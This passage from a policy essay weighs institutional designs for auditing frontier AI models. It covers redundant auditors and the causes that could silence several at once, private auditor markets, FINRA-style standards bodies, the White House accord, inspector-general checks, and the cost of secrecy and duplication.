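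| Arrangement | Chance that a bad finding stays hidden |
|---|---|
| One auditor | 30% |
| One body tests, another judges | 51% |
| One body tests, two judge separately | 36% |
| Two full audits, independent failures | 9% |
| Three full audits, independent failures | 2.7% |
| Two full audits, shared cause in 20% of cases | 21.25% |
| Three full audits, shared cause in 20% of cases | 20.2% |
| Two full audits, shared cause in 10% of cases | 11.4% |

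Adding a third auditor barely helps if whatever silences the first two also silences the third. Halving the risk from that shared cause helps far more, and may cost less than another audit.

A second auditor can also add false alarms. If each auditor wrongly fails 10% of safe models, independently, a government that acts on either report will restrict 19% of safe models. If it acts only when both fail a model, it will restrict 1%, but either auditor can then protect a dangerous model by not reporting it. A third test whenever the two disagree would avoid the choice between these rules.

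### What could silence several AI testers at once

In the United States, the testing centre, the NSA and the export control bureau all answer to the president. Their rivalry may lead one to expose another's mistakes, but any power the White House has to stop one of them from publishing extends to the others.

Testers at different bodies may also hope to work for the same few developers. A British tester and an American one answer to different governments, but both may want a job at Anthropic.

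Developers' control over access is a third shared cause. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy point out in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that developers currently grant access at their own discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement and one release at a time. Nguyen used to advise on AI at the NSA, and Tabassi at NIST. A developer that dislikes two testers' reports can deny both testers access to its next model. It can also admit only the milder tester, which again lets the developer choose its own auditor.

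Auditors can also fail together when nobody is pressuring them. If two auditors use the same questions, they miss the same dangers. If both rely on what the developer tells them about its safeguards, a developer that misleads one will probably mislead the other.

The best choice of second auditor depends on which shared cause of failure is most worrying. A foreign institute is outside the president's control but still needs the developer's permission to examine the model. An academic team with no interest in industry jobs may need that permission too, unless the model is free to download.

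### Tests in another country

National institutes have worked together since November 2024, when American, British and Singaporean experts led the first joint exercise of their international network, using Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Anyone could download that model, so Meta could not have kept an unwelcome tester out. The exercise mainly compared methods and did not test whether any institute would hide a bad result.

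Each government appoints and pays its own testers, can dismiss their head, and decides what they publish. Developers don't pay the testers, but they still decide which foreign institutes may test an unreleased model, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

A joint test, such as the American and British assessment of Kimi K3, is cheaper than two separate tests but gives less protection. The two teams share questions and agree on the wording before publication, so an error or a diplomatic worry can affect the whole report. It would be safer for each institute to test alone and record its result before seeing the other's. A government that wanted to soften its report would then know that another team already had a result to compare it with. Britain might still hesitate to contradict the United States in public, for example during trade talks.

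### Private auditors and who picks them

Stein and colleagues suggest a pool of private auditors, with audits assigned according to each firm's expertise. In a small pool, though, a developer can often guess which firm will audit it. If only one firm knows enough about biological weapons, the developer can offer it well-paid consulting work before the audit. Choosing at random from several qualified firms, as the researchers did in Gujarat, makes this harder. The public body still decides which firms belong to the pool, so a minister could have a harsh auditor removed.

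Other proposals leave more of the choice to developers or the industry. The table covers four of them, and also joint tests by governments.

| Proposal | Who appoints the auditor | Who pays | Who publishes | Who can dismiss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accredited private auditors | The developer, on standard terms | The developer, unless a better method emerges | Auditor and developer, with secrets removed | An accrediting body can bar the auditor |
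| Licensed private regulators | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer | Depends on the licence | The developer can switch; the government can revoke the licence |
| Industry standards body | Left open | Mostly the developers, jointly | Left open | Left open |
| White House accord | Apparently each company | Apparently each company | The auditor reports to a board committee | Apparently each company |
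| Joint national tests | Each government | Taxpayers | The governments | Each government, for its own staff |

**Accredited auditors.** Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want private auditors to examine a developer as a whole, including models it uses only internally, partly to avoid relying entirely on governments for technical skill. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties, and people moving between auditing and industry in either direction would face a cooling-off period. Standard terms would stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor. The paper also calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on developers.

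Auditors and companies could publish shortened or redacted reports, while boards, executives and sometimes regulators received the full version. The developer would have a chance to correct factual errors first. This is fair, but it also lets the developer argue for gentler wording, so keeping the earlier draft would help. Some of the paper's many authors work at organisations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and a market for audits could bring them more work.

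To supervise the auditors, Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit modelled on the PCAOB, the American body that inspects the auditors of listed companies. The non-profit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. A close copy of the PCAOB would share its political weakness. The SEC appoints the PCAOB's members, approves its budget and can dismiss them. It removed the PCAOB's chair in 2021, a few months after a change of president, and in 2025, after the next change, another chair left at the request of the SEC's new chairman. A levy on listed companies and brokers funds the PCAOB, so at least no single company or broker can cut off its funding.

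**Licensed regulators.** Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a different market in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set the outcomes it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, which would compete to find better and cheaper methods. The independent verification organisations in the July text of the FRONTIER Act are similar.

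Competition gives a private regulator a reason to please its customers, so the scheme depends on the government noticing when one becomes too lenient. Noticing this is practical for frequent harms, such as crashes of self-driving cars, but much harder for rare disasters. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1% under a strict regulator and 2% under a lenient one. The chance of five years without a catastrophe would be 95% under the strict regulator and 90% under the lenient one, so the government could hardly tell them apart by results. It would have to repeat some of the tests itself, which would require much of the expertise that the scheme was supposed to spare it from needing.

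In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, called for a new American standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which brokerage firms fund and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, a frontier model would have to pass them before it could be sold in the United States.

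Developers would have influence over this body because they would supply most of its money and, at first, could decline to take part. Hassabis also wants it to consult them when developing its first tests, and to write its own only once it has the technical capacity. The board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source AI, but he does not say who would choose or dismiss them, or who would publish the findings.

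FINRA has a mixed record. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that FINRA's former head of enforcement, Brad Bennett, has said that its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted", it did not label any. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms on investment disputes, found at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. SLCG's clients may profit from criticism of brokers, and there could be other reasons why FINRA did not use the power, but these are the failures one would expect if the brokerages that fund it had too much influence.

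FINRA requires its public governors to outnumber those from the industry. Nguyen and colleagues warn that this may not be enough, because the public members' interests can change over time. They propose funding different functions from different sources. Developers would pay for shared testing equipment, but no AI company would fund the work of defining "safe". Institutions with a record of public-interest work would run the evaluations, for example RAND, a research organisation with long experience of classified work, alongside a civil liberties group. Developers would commit both their money and their models for several years, so that they could not withdraw either after a bad report.

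That commitment would give developers less control over access and funding. RAND could still face political pressure because it depends heavily on US government contracts. The civil liberties group is a useful partner partly because its funders and opponents differ from RAND's.

The same shared causes affect the version that the White House considered. Kahn cites a Bloomberg report that the SEC would oversee the body. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can probably dismiss SEC commissioners at will, so the body could face pressure from both the industry that funds it and the White House. The administration circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that the plan had stalled.

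**The White House accord.** On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page voluntary agreement instead. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that each company is to have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor, and a board committee that receives the reports. This divides the work into four layers, but all four seem to depend on the company. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes the companies as agreeing to "partner" with an auditor, which suggests that each will find its own.

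Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over the whole scheme, and said he would choose someone to oversee it after consulting the industry. He called the accord "morally binding", but Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. A law could at least stop developers from skipping the audit. The consultancy EY says the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a House discussion draft from June, would make outside audits mandatory.

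People who fear the White House more than the industry tend to prefer private auditing. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) argues for independent standards and audits in place of a regulator under White House control. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, Steele (2026) replies in effect that industry bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. Both have a point, which is a reason to want two auditors that answer to different people.

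### Checking the public auditor

An inspector general or a national audit office could check a testing body without testing any models itself. It could compare the published report with the raw results and earlier drafts, ask why testers dropped a test, and find out who had contacted them.

In 2001 staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission drafted an order to close the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio for an inspection by the end of the year, but then let the plant run until February 2002. Soon after it closed, workers found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid. The commission's inspector general concluded that staff had delayed the shutdown largely to spare the owner the cost of closing early. The commission's chairman rejected that conclusion. The investigation came too late to prevent the damage, but the unissued order was important evidence, so an AI testing body should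 have to keep its drafts.

An inspector general inside the US government answers to the same president as the head of the testing centre, and the president can dismiss both. The GAO is a better check on political pressure because it works for Congress. Britain's National Audit Office has similar protection. Its head serves a single ten-year term, and the prime minister can nominate someone only with the agreement of the chair of the parliamentary accounts committee, who is usually an opposition politician. However, the law forbids the office to question the merits of government policy in its value-for-money reports. It could therefore examine how well the AI Security Institute had done its work, but not whether ministers had told the institute to study the wrong risks.

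Audit offices may also be better at checking procedure than substance. Olken's auditors in Java had this weakness, and a general auditor could easily approve a well-documented test that was far too lenient. To judge the test itself, an audit office would have to borrow AI specialists, some of whom would come from the same few employers.

### What secrecy and duplication cost

Every additional tester is another place secrets can leak from. If each of five bodies independently had a 2% chance of a serious leak in a year, the chance of at least one would be nearly 10%. Nguyen and colleagues expect that a body with early access to every developer's models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies.

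But too much secrecy removes the benefit of a second audit. If both reports are classified and go only to the White House, nobody outside it can see that they disagree. Nguyen and colleagues suggest three levels of disclosure: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details of dangerous capabilities. They want the levels fixed before the first classified finding, because officials tend to classify more and more when limits are vague. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump in September to publish the secret American testing framework too.

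Duplication also takes time and money. If the US testing centre spent its whole $10 million on 24 audits a year, each would cost about $420,000, and a second body would need another $10 million to repeat them all. Repeating a random fifth would cost about $2 million, and any tester who hid a result would still face a one-in-five chance that another body would test the same model. The developer would have to supply staff and computing power for each repeat. If two bodies had to take turns within a 30-day window, each would have only about 15 days, so working at the same time would be better.

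Two honest teams may also get different results because they gave the model different tools or numbers of attempts. A developer could then quote the milder result, while a hostile minister could quote the harsher one. Before testing starts, the bodies can agree how large a difference would require a third test and who would run it.
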